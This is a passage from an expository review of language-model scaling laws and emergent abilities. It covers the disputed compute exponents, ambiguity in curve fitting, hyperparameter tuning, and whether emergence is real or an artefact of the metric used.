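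The last layer turns a model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10 per cent in the larger models and about 90 per cent in the smallest, which changes the slope of the curve. During the warm-up, the opening phase of training, the updates start small and grow. In the original set-up this phase lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, at least as long as the ideal training run for small models, so those models seemed to need more text than they did. The schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference.

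Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song recalculated Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula without those parameters, for models as small as Kaplan's, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models to check this, and found an exponent of 0.49 counting every parameter and 0.74 leaving out the embeddings.

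They also show algebraically that, with this way of counting, the relation between compute and the best model size for small models is a gentle curve on logarithmic axes, not the straight line of a power law. The curve looks straight over the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied, so a close fit over several orders of magnitude didn't guarantee that the formula was right.

The same recalculation reconciles the exponents for loss. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.155 or 0.178, depending on whose estimates of the constants one uses. When Pearce and Song restricted the formula to small models, left out the embeddings and fitted a curve without a floor, they got 0.066 to 0.069. Kaplan and colleagues had reported 0.057 before their batch-size correction. The floor is also uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69, while the research group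 Epoch AI, reanalysing data from the same study, put it at 1.82. That difference is larger than the gap between the two invented curves at 100 units.

A scaling law can be refuted. Kaplan and colleagues made a definite claim about the best split of compute between parameters and text, and a better model trained on a different split contradicted it. The weak hypothesis was not refuted, because both teams agreed that loss falls as a power law of compute, and partly because it is vaguer than either team's version.

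Researchers are still revising the formula for loss. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that keeps the separate terms of Hoffmann and colleagues for parameters and data but raises their sum to a further power, an idea borrowed from Kaplan and colleagues. The gap between its recommended ratio of tokens to parameters and Chinchilla's grows with compute, reaching a factor of a hundred at the scale of the largest current models. The claim that loss follows a power law covers both formulas, so a result that refuted one might not refute the other.

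### Many curves for the same data

Outsiders often can't check a published scaling law. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 gave a fitted law. Only 28 described how the curve was fitted, and 19 supplied the analysis code. Papers that reported their number of data points used from four to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 papers involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond the data a law can be trusted, so it is unclear how large an error at a much greater scale should count against it.

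The fitting procedure adds uncertainty to a power law's predictions. A computer usually improves many starting guesses at the constants and reports the set with the smallest error. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched four published collections of training runs for other sets of constants that match the data at least as well as the reported one. They then extended each curve to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Some of this spread came from poor optimisation, since the usual procedure had missed the best possible fit by 2 to 180 per cent. But in an artificial dataset, two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold.

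Testing a single fitted curve is therefore of little use, because if a larger model's loss falls off it, another curve that fits the old data equally well may pass through the new point. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that finds the highest and lowest losses predicted at a given scale by curves that fit the data almost as well as the best one. A result outside that band would count against all of those curves. The band may be wide, in which case the data support only a weak prediction, but researchers would still know in advance which results would be surprising.

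### The excuse of poor tuning

A scaling law describes the lowest loss that a model can reach with a given amount of compute, but a training run shows only that the lowest loss is no higher than the one it reached. A single run that beats the predicted loss by more than the measurement error therefore contradicts the formula, while a run that falls short does not, because better hyperparameters might have lowered its loss. Chinchilla refuted the older rule by doing better than a supposedly optimal design. The flattening that sceptics expect is harder to establish, because it would appear as runs that fall short of the prediction.

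Lourie and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained more than 3,800 combinations of seven hyperparameters, chosen at random, in models of 4 million to 268 million parameters. They fitted laws to the sizes up to 34 million and checked them against the larger ones. What they saw depended on how many combinations they used at each size:

| Combinations per model size | Result |
|---|---|
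| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | No reliable estimate |
| 64 | A clear law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Other choices mattered much less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law, even though the counting rule accounted for much of the difference between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results. Both can be true because a counting rule can distort the recommended split between parameters and text while the loss still falls along a recognisable curve.

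Small models are harder to tune because good settings are rarer. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include at least one such combination about 28 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 73 per cent for the larger one. Even 0.1 bits per character is a coarse standard, because at about four characters per token it is close to 0.3 in the units of the invented example, more than the gap between the two curves at 1,000 units.

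Blaming the settings is thus often correct, which also makes it a convenient excuse. Any test of the power law assumes that the settings were good enough, which is an auxiliary assumption of the kind Duhem described. No finite search can prove that better settings don't exist, so a researcher who finds no power law after trying 256 combinations can always try 1,000.

Some researchers go further and use the law to judge the tuning. Porian and colleagues found that loss followed a predictable curve in their tuned experiment but not in the others, and suggested that a predictable trend indicates well-chosen settings. Lourie and colleagues advise that if no scaling law appears, the hyperparameters, the model or the code probably has a fault. This advice is sensible for debugging, but using it to test the law is circular, because it treats every departure from the law as evidence of a faulty experiment.

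Lourie and colleagues offer a check on tuning that doesn't depend on the power law. Near the best settings, loss tends to rise like the sides of a bowl, with some random noise. If so, the share of random combinations whose loss is within a distance d of the best should shrink in proportion to d^(g/2), before allowing for the noise, where g is the number of independent directions in which changing the settings noticeably affects the loss. With g = 4, halving the distance leaves a quarter as many combinations. Researchers can compare the best results of a random search with this pattern at a single model size. If the results don't fit the pattern, the search has probably not reached the best settings. If they do fit and the losses at different sizes still don't follow a power law, bad tuning is a much less plausible explanation.

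The team's own case study shows that the excuse is still tempting. It compared two positions for the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. The older position, after each block of the network, passed the check only among the very best results, and the team concluded that it had apparently found the optimum. The scaling law for that design was still less accurate than the one for the newer design, and the team said that further tuning could improve it. That may be true, but the check is useful as a test only if passing it sometimes rules out poor tuning as the explanation for an inaccurate law.

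As models grow, good settings become more common, and the estimated number of directions that matter falls to about one. If this continues well beyond 268 million parameters, a departure from the law would be harder to blame on tuning in a very large model than in a small one. It would also take far more compute to investigate. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, so nobody will search hundreds of combinations of settings at the largest scales.

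Small models alone can't show whether the law holds either. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes, the fits agreed near the data but gave widely different estimates of the loss floor. The best tests are therefore modest extrapolations from well-tuned models. In one such test, Porian and colleagues used their fitted laws to choose the size and settings of a model with about three times the compute of any run in the fit. They trained it once and got a loss of 2.943, in line with the predicted trend. A clear miss would have been hard to explain away, because they had fixed the settings beforehand.

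### What small exponents imply

Some critics accept the power law and argue that it counts against language models. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, compare language model scaling with the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. The error of that method falls with an exponent of 0.5, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times the computation. A tenfold cut takes ten billion times the computation with an exponent of 0.1, and 10^20 times with Kaplan's 0.05. Coveney and Succi conclude that scaling cannot feasibly make language models reliable enough for science.

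The arithmetic is right, but it applies a law without a floor to the total loss. Cutting a loss of 3.70 tenfold would bring it to 0.37, far below any current estimate of the floor, so no amount of compute could do it. More compute can lower only the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor. With an exponent of 0.15, cutting that part tenfold takes about 5 million times the compute, so the point about diminishing returns stands.

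The inference from loss to reliability is weaker. Coveney and Succi treat loss as the error of a calculation, then concede that this isn't entirely correct, since a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm. They also limit the argument to plain language models, excluding those trained to reason at length. Language models have helped write computer-checked proofs, which shows that a system that includes a fallible model can produce reliable results if something else checks the model's output.

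Small exponents make the weak hypothesis harder to test. When each tenfold increase in compute changes the loss only slightly, rival formulas predict similar losses over any range of compute that a university laboratory can afford. The few companies that can afford a wider range have commercial reasons to keep their results private.

### Whether the weak hypothesis is interesting

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak hypothesis falsifiable but "empirically uninteresting", because the failure of the scaling laws would matter little if ability didn't follow from loss.

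Yet their own paper describes how engineers rely on these laws to compare designs on small models and to choose the number of parameters and the amount of data before an expensive run. Pearce and Song say that the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann over these laws led developers to use vast amounts of compute inefficiently. A developer choosing between two curves that differ 14-fold in the compute needed for the same loss has a strong reason to find out which is right.

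This reply doesn't fully answer the philosophers, because developers wouldn't pay for a lower loss unless they expected better models from it. The law's practical value therefore rests on the same link between loss and ability that the strong hypothesis asserts. But planning requires only a much weaker version of that link, in which a lower loss usually means a more useful model, even if no new ability appears. Planning also gives developers a reason to test the law honestly, since a company that wrongly blames its settings for a disappointing run may spend even more on the next one.

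## The case that emergent abilities are real

A scaling law forecasts loss, but when researchers tested the first very large language models on particular tasks, some scores stayed near chance as loss fell, then climbed steeply to well above chance once training compute passed some threshold. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected these cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and called the abilities emergent. They took the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that large systems have properties that nobody could foresee by studying a few of their parts.

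The largest model in their survey was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Newer models have long since surpassed these results, but researchers still draw on them when arguing about emergence.

### Three-digit addition

The best-known example comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8 per cent right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 per cent. Loss fell smoothly over the same range. Ganguli and colleagues consider these results compatible because any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. They compare this to weather forecasting, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day.

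GPT-3 had probably not memorised the sums it was tested on. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, searched the training text for 2,000 of the test additions and found only 17, though it checked only two ways of writing a sum and may have missed some. Many of the model's wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, a mistake typical of someone doing the calculation.

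### The cases collected in 2022

Wei and colleagues looked for the flat-then-rising pattern in published results for several model families and trained no new models. Most of the results came from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples before the question and the model's parameters stay the same. The table gives some of their cases, with the increase in training compute between the last model near chance and the first one clearly above it.

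| Task | Model family | Last size near chance | First size above chance | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 1.9 times |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 5 times |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion | 43 times |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Chinchilla | 7 billion | 70 billion | 66 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 times |

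Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is the most persuasive of these cases. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its training objective or its design, which let it read text in one direction only. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM, trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, later scored above chance without that change, so GPT-3's failure had not shown a limit of the design.

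Wei and colleagues also counted a technique as emergent if it helped only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only when models were trained with about 10^23 operations. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at about the same amount of training.

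These thresholds differ between model families. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while the largest versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, although both had more parameters and training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better training data or a better design. Another team soon got instruction tuning to work in a model with 11 billion parameters. A threshold therefore applies only to a family of models trained in a particular way, and a forecast based only on compute leaves out much of what determines it.

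### Measuring a breakthrough

BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers, came with two formulas for describing how a score changes with scale. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), a study of how results vary with the random seed, sets them out. Arrange the models from smallest to largest and call the change in score from each model to the next a step. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to the smaller model. Then:

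Linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

Breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

One huge step raises the mean a lot but hardly affects the median, so a task on which most steps are tiny and one is huge gets a high breakthroughness and a low linearity. Three invented sets of scores show this.

| Scores of five models, smallest first | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
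| 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 1, 8, 80 | 2.2 | 16 |
| 25.0, 25.1, 25.0, 25.1, 28.0 | 2.1 | 30 |

The last row has the highest breakthroughness, though its score rose by only three points. The formula measures the shape of a rise, not whether the rise matters. It also uses model sizes only to order the models, so a wide gap between neighbouring sizes can create a breakthrough. If someone trained a sixth model for the second row, sized between the last two, and it scored 44, that row's breakthroughness would drop from 16 to 11.

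The number of breakthroughs also depends on the cut-off. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, which supports their view that the metric creates the jumps. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that Schaeffer and colleagues required a breakthroughness above 100, and they think values from 20 to 100 might also count as emergence. Neither standard would include the second row of the table, which looks much like GPT-3 learning to add.

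Wei and colleagues classified all 210 BIG-bench tasks by eye. Two of them went through the tasks together and labelled a task emergent only when they agreed. About 40 tasks fitted none of their categories, some because they had too few questions to give a reliable trend. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Analogical reasoning and emotional understanding had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks, while arithmetic, the source of the most famous example, had a fairly low share. This agrees with Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint that the strong hypothesis doesn't indicate which abilities should come next.

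*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) links loss to ability more directly. On six tasks that showed breakthroughs, scores rose steeply once the model's held-out loss fell below about 2.1. At the same point, models with 30 billion and 175 billion parameters began to separate the right options from the wrong ones. Across 74 BIG-bench tasks, models of different sizes had similar accuracy when they had similar loss. The strong hypothesis implies this kind of connection. But the researchers chose the six tasks for their breakthroughs, so the result doesn't indicate how common breakthroughs are.

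### Four meanings of "emergent"

The term spread quickly, and its meaning shifted. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of the 2022 paper within four years. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines emergent abilities as ones that "appear suddenly", but the word "suddenly" is not in Wei and colleagues' one-sentence definition. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell found in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that some researchers call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model to have it. Berti and colleagues write that the media tend to use the term for anything a model can pick up from its prompt.

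Someone who calls an ability emergent may therefore mean that small models lack it, that it appears abruptly, that nobody could have extrapolated it from small models, or that nobody trained for it. An ability can meet any of these conditions without meeting the others, and the evidence from 2022 supported some of them much better than the rest.

Judging by scores alone, there was good evidence that small models lacked the abilities. But Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers to six BIG-bench tasks, and it improved even among models that scored no better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) gives an example of how this can happen. When researchers asked models of increasing size who the first and second presidents of the United States were, the smallest gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones favoured George Washington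 for both questions, and only the largest got both right. The models in the middle had learned that the questions were about presidents, but they would still score zero on the second one.

The evidence that abilities arrive sharply was weaker, because many model families had wide gaps between sizes, which can make a smooth rise look like a jump. The GPT-3 arithmetic result is better evidence because most neighbouring sizes are close together. Even there, accuracy on three-digit addition reached only 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters, and most of the improvement came between that model and the next largest, which used 14 times as much compute.

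Almost by definition, nobody could have extrapolated the abilities from scores at chance, because a flat line contains no sign of a later rise. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei writes that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, whereas some behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. This was a fair description of the methods available at the time, but some other measurement of small models might still have made the abilities predictable, and Wei agreed that finding one would be very significant.

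Hardly anyone disputes that many of these abilities appeared without developers training for them. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of GPT-3 multiplying two-digit numbers without explicit training. But the same is true of abilities that nobody calls emergent. GPT-3 set a record on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, without special training for it, and its scores there had risen smoothly with scale. Even without explicit training, a model gets some practice at arithmetic, because the web pages it is trained to predict contain some.

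### Learning from examples in the prompt

A rival explanation for the rise in scores is that larger models became better at in-context learning, which is working out a task from examples in the prompt. This one improvement would have raised their scores on many tasks without their acquiring a new ability for each. Instruction tuning helps in a similar way, because it trains a model to follow a description of the task.

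Lu and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team ran 22 tasks on models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) and tried to separate the effects of prompt examples, instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting. Without examples, the models scored only slightly above chance and showed no emergent abilities on 20 of the tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge of Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the apparent emergence of reasoning depends on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning raises scores without producing genuine reasoning.

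GPT-3's original results partly support the view that in-context learning explains emergent abilities. When the model had to restore scrambled words, its scores fell by half or more if the prompt contained one solved example instead of 100, and with no examples it could rarely solve any of the puzzles. But without examples, the largest GPT-3 correctly answered 54 per cent of analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Examples raised its score to 65 per cent. The team also reported reasonable performance on moderately hard arithmetic without examples, which is difficult to explain by in-context learning alone.

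Later evidence shows how much can depend on in-context learning. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on Basque text, once with some English mixed in and once without. Both versions reached almost the same loss on Basque. The version with English jumped by eight percentage points on Basque test questions. The version without English, which had lost most of its in-context learning within the first 2,000 training steps, never made a similar jump. This result supports Lu and colleagues and counts against the view that loss alone determines ability.

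Berti and colleagues argue that newer models have made Lu and colleagues' findings less relevant. They point to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 96 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. This is a weak reply, because developers had trained the newer models heavily to follow instructions, and Lu and colleagues already accept that such training raises scores. Comparing the same model with examples, with instructions only and with neither, as *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends, would be more informative.

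A stronger reply is that small models are bad at in-context learning itself. On the analogy questions, the largest GPT-3 gained much more from examples than smaller versions did. If Lu and colleagues are right, there may be one emergent ability instead of dozens, and emergence would be much less mysterious if that ability grows predictably. But a single ability doesn't explain why GPT-3 started to add at 13 billion parameters while PaLM needed far more to beat chance on Word in Context, so each task must also require something else.

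### Looking for a mechanism

Krakauer and colleagues think that a graph of scores can't establish emergence. In physics, fluids count as emergent because a few quantities, such as pressure and total mass, predict their behaviour without anyone tracking the molecules. Emergence in this sense need not involve an abrupt change. By the same standard, a language model's ability is emergent only if the network has formed a simpler internal organisation that explains it. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and note that most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against it.

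A few abilities have some evidence of this kind. Berti and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues found a three-stage mechanism for abstract rules in models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The first stage turns words into abstract variables, so "dog, cat, dog" and "red, blue, red" both become ABA. The second continues the pattern, and the third turns the result back into a word. Four versions of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, lacked a robust form of the first stage and did badly on the task. This suggests a real difference in how the larger models work, but GPT-2 is also older and was trained on different data, so size may not be the only cause.

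Theoretical work on an artificial task provides a clearer case. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a network can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. A network with too few layers lacks the ability, however its answers are scored. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to the claim that emergence is a mirage. The result shows that real thresholds can exist, but this threshold is in the number of layers, and researchers would still have to show that addition or exam questions work the same way.

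### Why emergence matters for safety

Developers often test ideas and look for risks on small models first because large ones are expensive to train. If a dangerous ability appeared as abruptly as addition seemed to, these tests would give false reassurance. A developer might find that a model almost always fails at some harmful task, train another with 14 times the compute, and discover that it usually succeeds. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic warned in 2022 that harmful abilities could arrive this way and be hard to anticipate, though their own examples of abrupt gains were harmless.

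Developers can also misjudge a technique if they test it only on small models. Someone who tried chain-of-thought prompting or instruction tuning only on small models in 2021 would have concluded that it did nothing or made them worse. A safety test that left out such techniques for that reason could underestimate what a large model can do. Better data or training can also give smaller models an ability that only larger ones had before, and a rule that requires testing only above a fixed amount of compute would miss those smaller models.

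Another danger is that developers may not know about a model's ability even when it improves gradually. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend, a task that they think nobody should give to a language model. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent of COMPAS, a commercial system for the same purpose. When the descriptions included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. Accuracy increased with size without an obvious jump. The developers had not built the model for this purpose and learned that it could do the task only because they tested it.

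The objection that nobody can test for every possible ability also matters in practice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. Developers have a better chance of noticing an ability early if people already worry about it. Wei and colleagues' loss measurements show that small models can improve at a task while their scores stay at chance, so a developer who measured only the scores would miss a possible warning. However, Wei and colleagues could not use these measurements to predict when the scores would rise.

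## The case that emergent abilities are artefacts of the metric

Wei and colleagues had noticed that a model's loss on the right answers could improve while its score stayed at chance. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues used this observation to explain emergent abilities, by which they meant abilities that appear sharply and unpredictably. They argued that a model's predictions may improve smoothly with scale while the researcher's metric makes the improvement look like a jump.

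### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Schaeffer and colleagues start by assuming that a model's loss on the tokens of the right answer falls as a power law of the number of parameters, though their argument would work with any smooth decline. Their formula lets the loss approach zero, which is reasonable for arithmetic because a sum has only one right answer and a perfect model could be certain of it.

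The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right token, so p = e^(−loss). Exact match gives credit only if all n tokens of the answer are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^n, or e^(−n × loss). Token edit distance counts the token changes, additions and deletions needed to correct the answer. For an answer of the right length, the expected distance is n(1 − p).

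The table applies these formulas to a ten-token answer, with an invented loss that halves each time the model grows tenfold.

| Relative size | Loss per token | p | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.007 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0625 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.6 |

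The last two columns describe the same answers. The two smallest models seem unable to do the task when scored by exact match, while the largest gets more than half the answers right. But each model gets fewer tokens wrong than the next smaller one, and the biggest improvement comes at the first step. The loss halves at every step, so nothing unusual happens in the model where exact match rises sharply.

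When answers are longer, exact-match accuracy starts to rise at a larger model size. A 20-token answer at a loss of 0.5 per token has the same chance of being fully right as a 10-token answer at a loss of 1, so doubling the length moves the whole exact-match column down one row. On a logarithmic axis, the curve shifts towards larger models but keeps its shape. A given range of model sizes then covers more of the flat part, which makes abilities tested with long answers look more emergent.

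### Small tests and small successes

A small test adds to the effect. The second model in the table has a true accuracy of 0.7 per cent. On a test of 100 questions it would get none right about half the time, since 0.993^100 is about 0.5, and a researcher would then conclude that it lacked the ability. The smallest model would need some 22,000 questions to get one right on average. Small models often get individual tokens wrong, so even a short test can measure their token error rate well.

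Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, accept this part of the argument but object to changing the metric, because a metric that rises smoothly does not explain a sudden rise in the score people care about. Their method, PassUntil, keeps the original standard of success and samples answers to each question until one passes, up to about 100,000 times. The estimated success rate is the number of passing answers divided by the number of attempts. Small models succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts on some tasks, and the rate rose steadily with size. An ordinary test would have recorded these rates as zero. The method does not yet work for multiple-choice questions, where a guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time.

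### GPT-3's arithmetic under another metric

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned versions, because outsiders could query those models. The available models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The team showed each model two solved examples and asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones.

Scores on four- or five-digit answers showed the familiar jump under exact match. The team then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance and reported a smooth improvement. When they generated more test questions, every model scored above chance even under exact match. As answers got longer, exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically and edit distance rose roughly in proportion, as the formulas predict.

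Berti and colleagues think the curves are less smooth than this suggests. They point to irregular steps in the edit-distance results and object that the plots for the larger tests use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10 to 100 per cent looks no bigger than one from 1 to 10. Schaeffer and colleagues described the match with their formula as qualitative and did not test the fit statistically. Their two largest models differ 26-fold in size, and the data do not cover the sizes in between.

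The formula can be used to check how much of GPT-3's best-known jump comes from the metric. Halving the loss changes the exact-match score to its square root, so in the table 0.08 becomes 0.29 and then 0.54. One halving can add at most 25 percentage points. But GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 per cent between versions that differ about 13-fold in size. For p^n to reproduce that, the loss on the answers must have fallen about elevenfold.

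Such a fall does not require a break in the curve. A power law through those two scores implies a score of 0.9 per cent for the version with 6.7 billion parameters, and Berti and colleagues give 1 per cent for a model of about that size. However, the exponent would have to be about 0.93, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.076 for the loss on text in general. The metric can explain why the early progress was invisible, but not why the loss on addition fell so much faster.

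### The metrics that show emergence

Most other model families were closed to outsiders, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that the jumps should appear under every reasonable metric if models gain abilities suddenly, but mostly under a few if the metrics produce them.

The jumps did cluster in a list of emergent cases that Wei had compiled by hand. They appeared under only 4 of the 39 preferred metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92 per cent of them. Multiple-choice grade gives a model 1 if it assigns the most probability to the right option and 0 otherwise.

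*From Approximation to Emergence* describes how a metric of the second kind can produce a sudden jump. Each question has a hidden score that rises gradually with scale, and the metric reports the share of questions whose hidden score has passed a threshold. If the questions are similarly hard for the model, most pass the threshold at about the same scale and the reported score jumps. If their difficulty varies widely, they pass it at very different scales and the reported score climbs slowly.

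The strength of the 92 per cent figure as evidence depends on how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. If nine in ten of its results used them, most emergent cases would fall under them whether or not the metrics caused the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, so jumps could also have appeared under other metrics.

They also made a more direct check with Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs BIG-bench had published. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth. The jumps disappeared. In the simplest form of the Brier score, where lower is better, a probability of 0.4 on the right option scores 0.36 and a probability of 0.6 scores 0.16. With two options, the same change would raise the multiple-choice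 grade from 0 to 1. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this check, and say that one, on Swahili proverbs, did not look emergent under the original metric either.

Chance may explain some of the reported cases. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, or nearly 90,000 combinations, though Schaeffer and colleagues put the number at about a million. Anyone who searches that many curves for sudden rises will probably find some that are only noise.

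### Emergence on demand in image models

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of abrupt abilities in image models, so they set out to produce some. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error was smoothly lower in larger networks. They then defined a metric that counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off. With a suitable cut-off, the score stayed near zero as the networks grew and then rose sharply.

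They got similar curves from networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network labelled every character in a group correctly. A network that is right 90 per cent of the time on single characters gets every character right in 59 per cent of groups of five and 35 per cent of groups of ten.

This experiment shows that a harsh metric is enough to make ordinary progress look emergent, but evidence that metrics caused the jumps in language models has to come from GPT-3 and LaMDA.

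### What Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim

In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages. They say that nothing in the paper should be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

The wording softened during 2023. In the May preprint, the caption to the main diagram concluded that the choice of metric creates emergent abilities. In the published version, the caption concludes that the choice of metric can explain them without any fundamental change in the models, although its opening line keeps the stronger claim.

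The team could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which supplied many of the original cases. They also accepted that some abilities might have other explanations. The power law for loss might have real breaks, or a task might require several separate skills that only a large network is likely to have all at once.

Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, published an article about the paper that went much further, with a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Results on two arithmetic tasks and a few BIG-bench questions cannot support such a forecast.

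### Whether partial credit matters

In a reply to this and similar criticisms, Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but denies that this makes emergence unimportant. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary and a poor measure of whether the model can add. Researchers also work to improve whatever a benchmark measures, so Wei thinks a benchmark should measure what people need.

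Wei is right about what users need, and this also matters for safety, since a program that attacks a computer either works or fails. But Wei's reply doesn't show that anything sudden happened inside the model, because a model can improve steadily and still fail a task until it can do every part of it.

Some critics attributed the sharp rises to the graphs' logarithmic horizontal axis, but Wei replotted one result on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Others said any curve would look smooth with enough model sizes. Wei accepts that this may be true, but replies that the score would still be flat below some size, and that nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part.

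That last point is the most damaging to the metric account because it concerns prediction. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth substitute metric could predict exact-match scores. He suggested testing this by measuring loss and accuracy in small models, extrapolating the loss to a large model, and converting the result into an exact-match score.

Two years after the original paper, Schaeffer and a different team examined the conversion step in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025). They used eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. They fitted a formula that relates the share of problems a model solves to the probability it gives to reference solutions. The fitted constants stayed almost the same even when the team used only models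 trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the largest model's compute. The smooth measure thus has a stable relation to the score, which Wei had doubted. However, the formula's forecasts for the largest model were, overall, only about as accurate as forecasts from compute alone.

### Errors that come together

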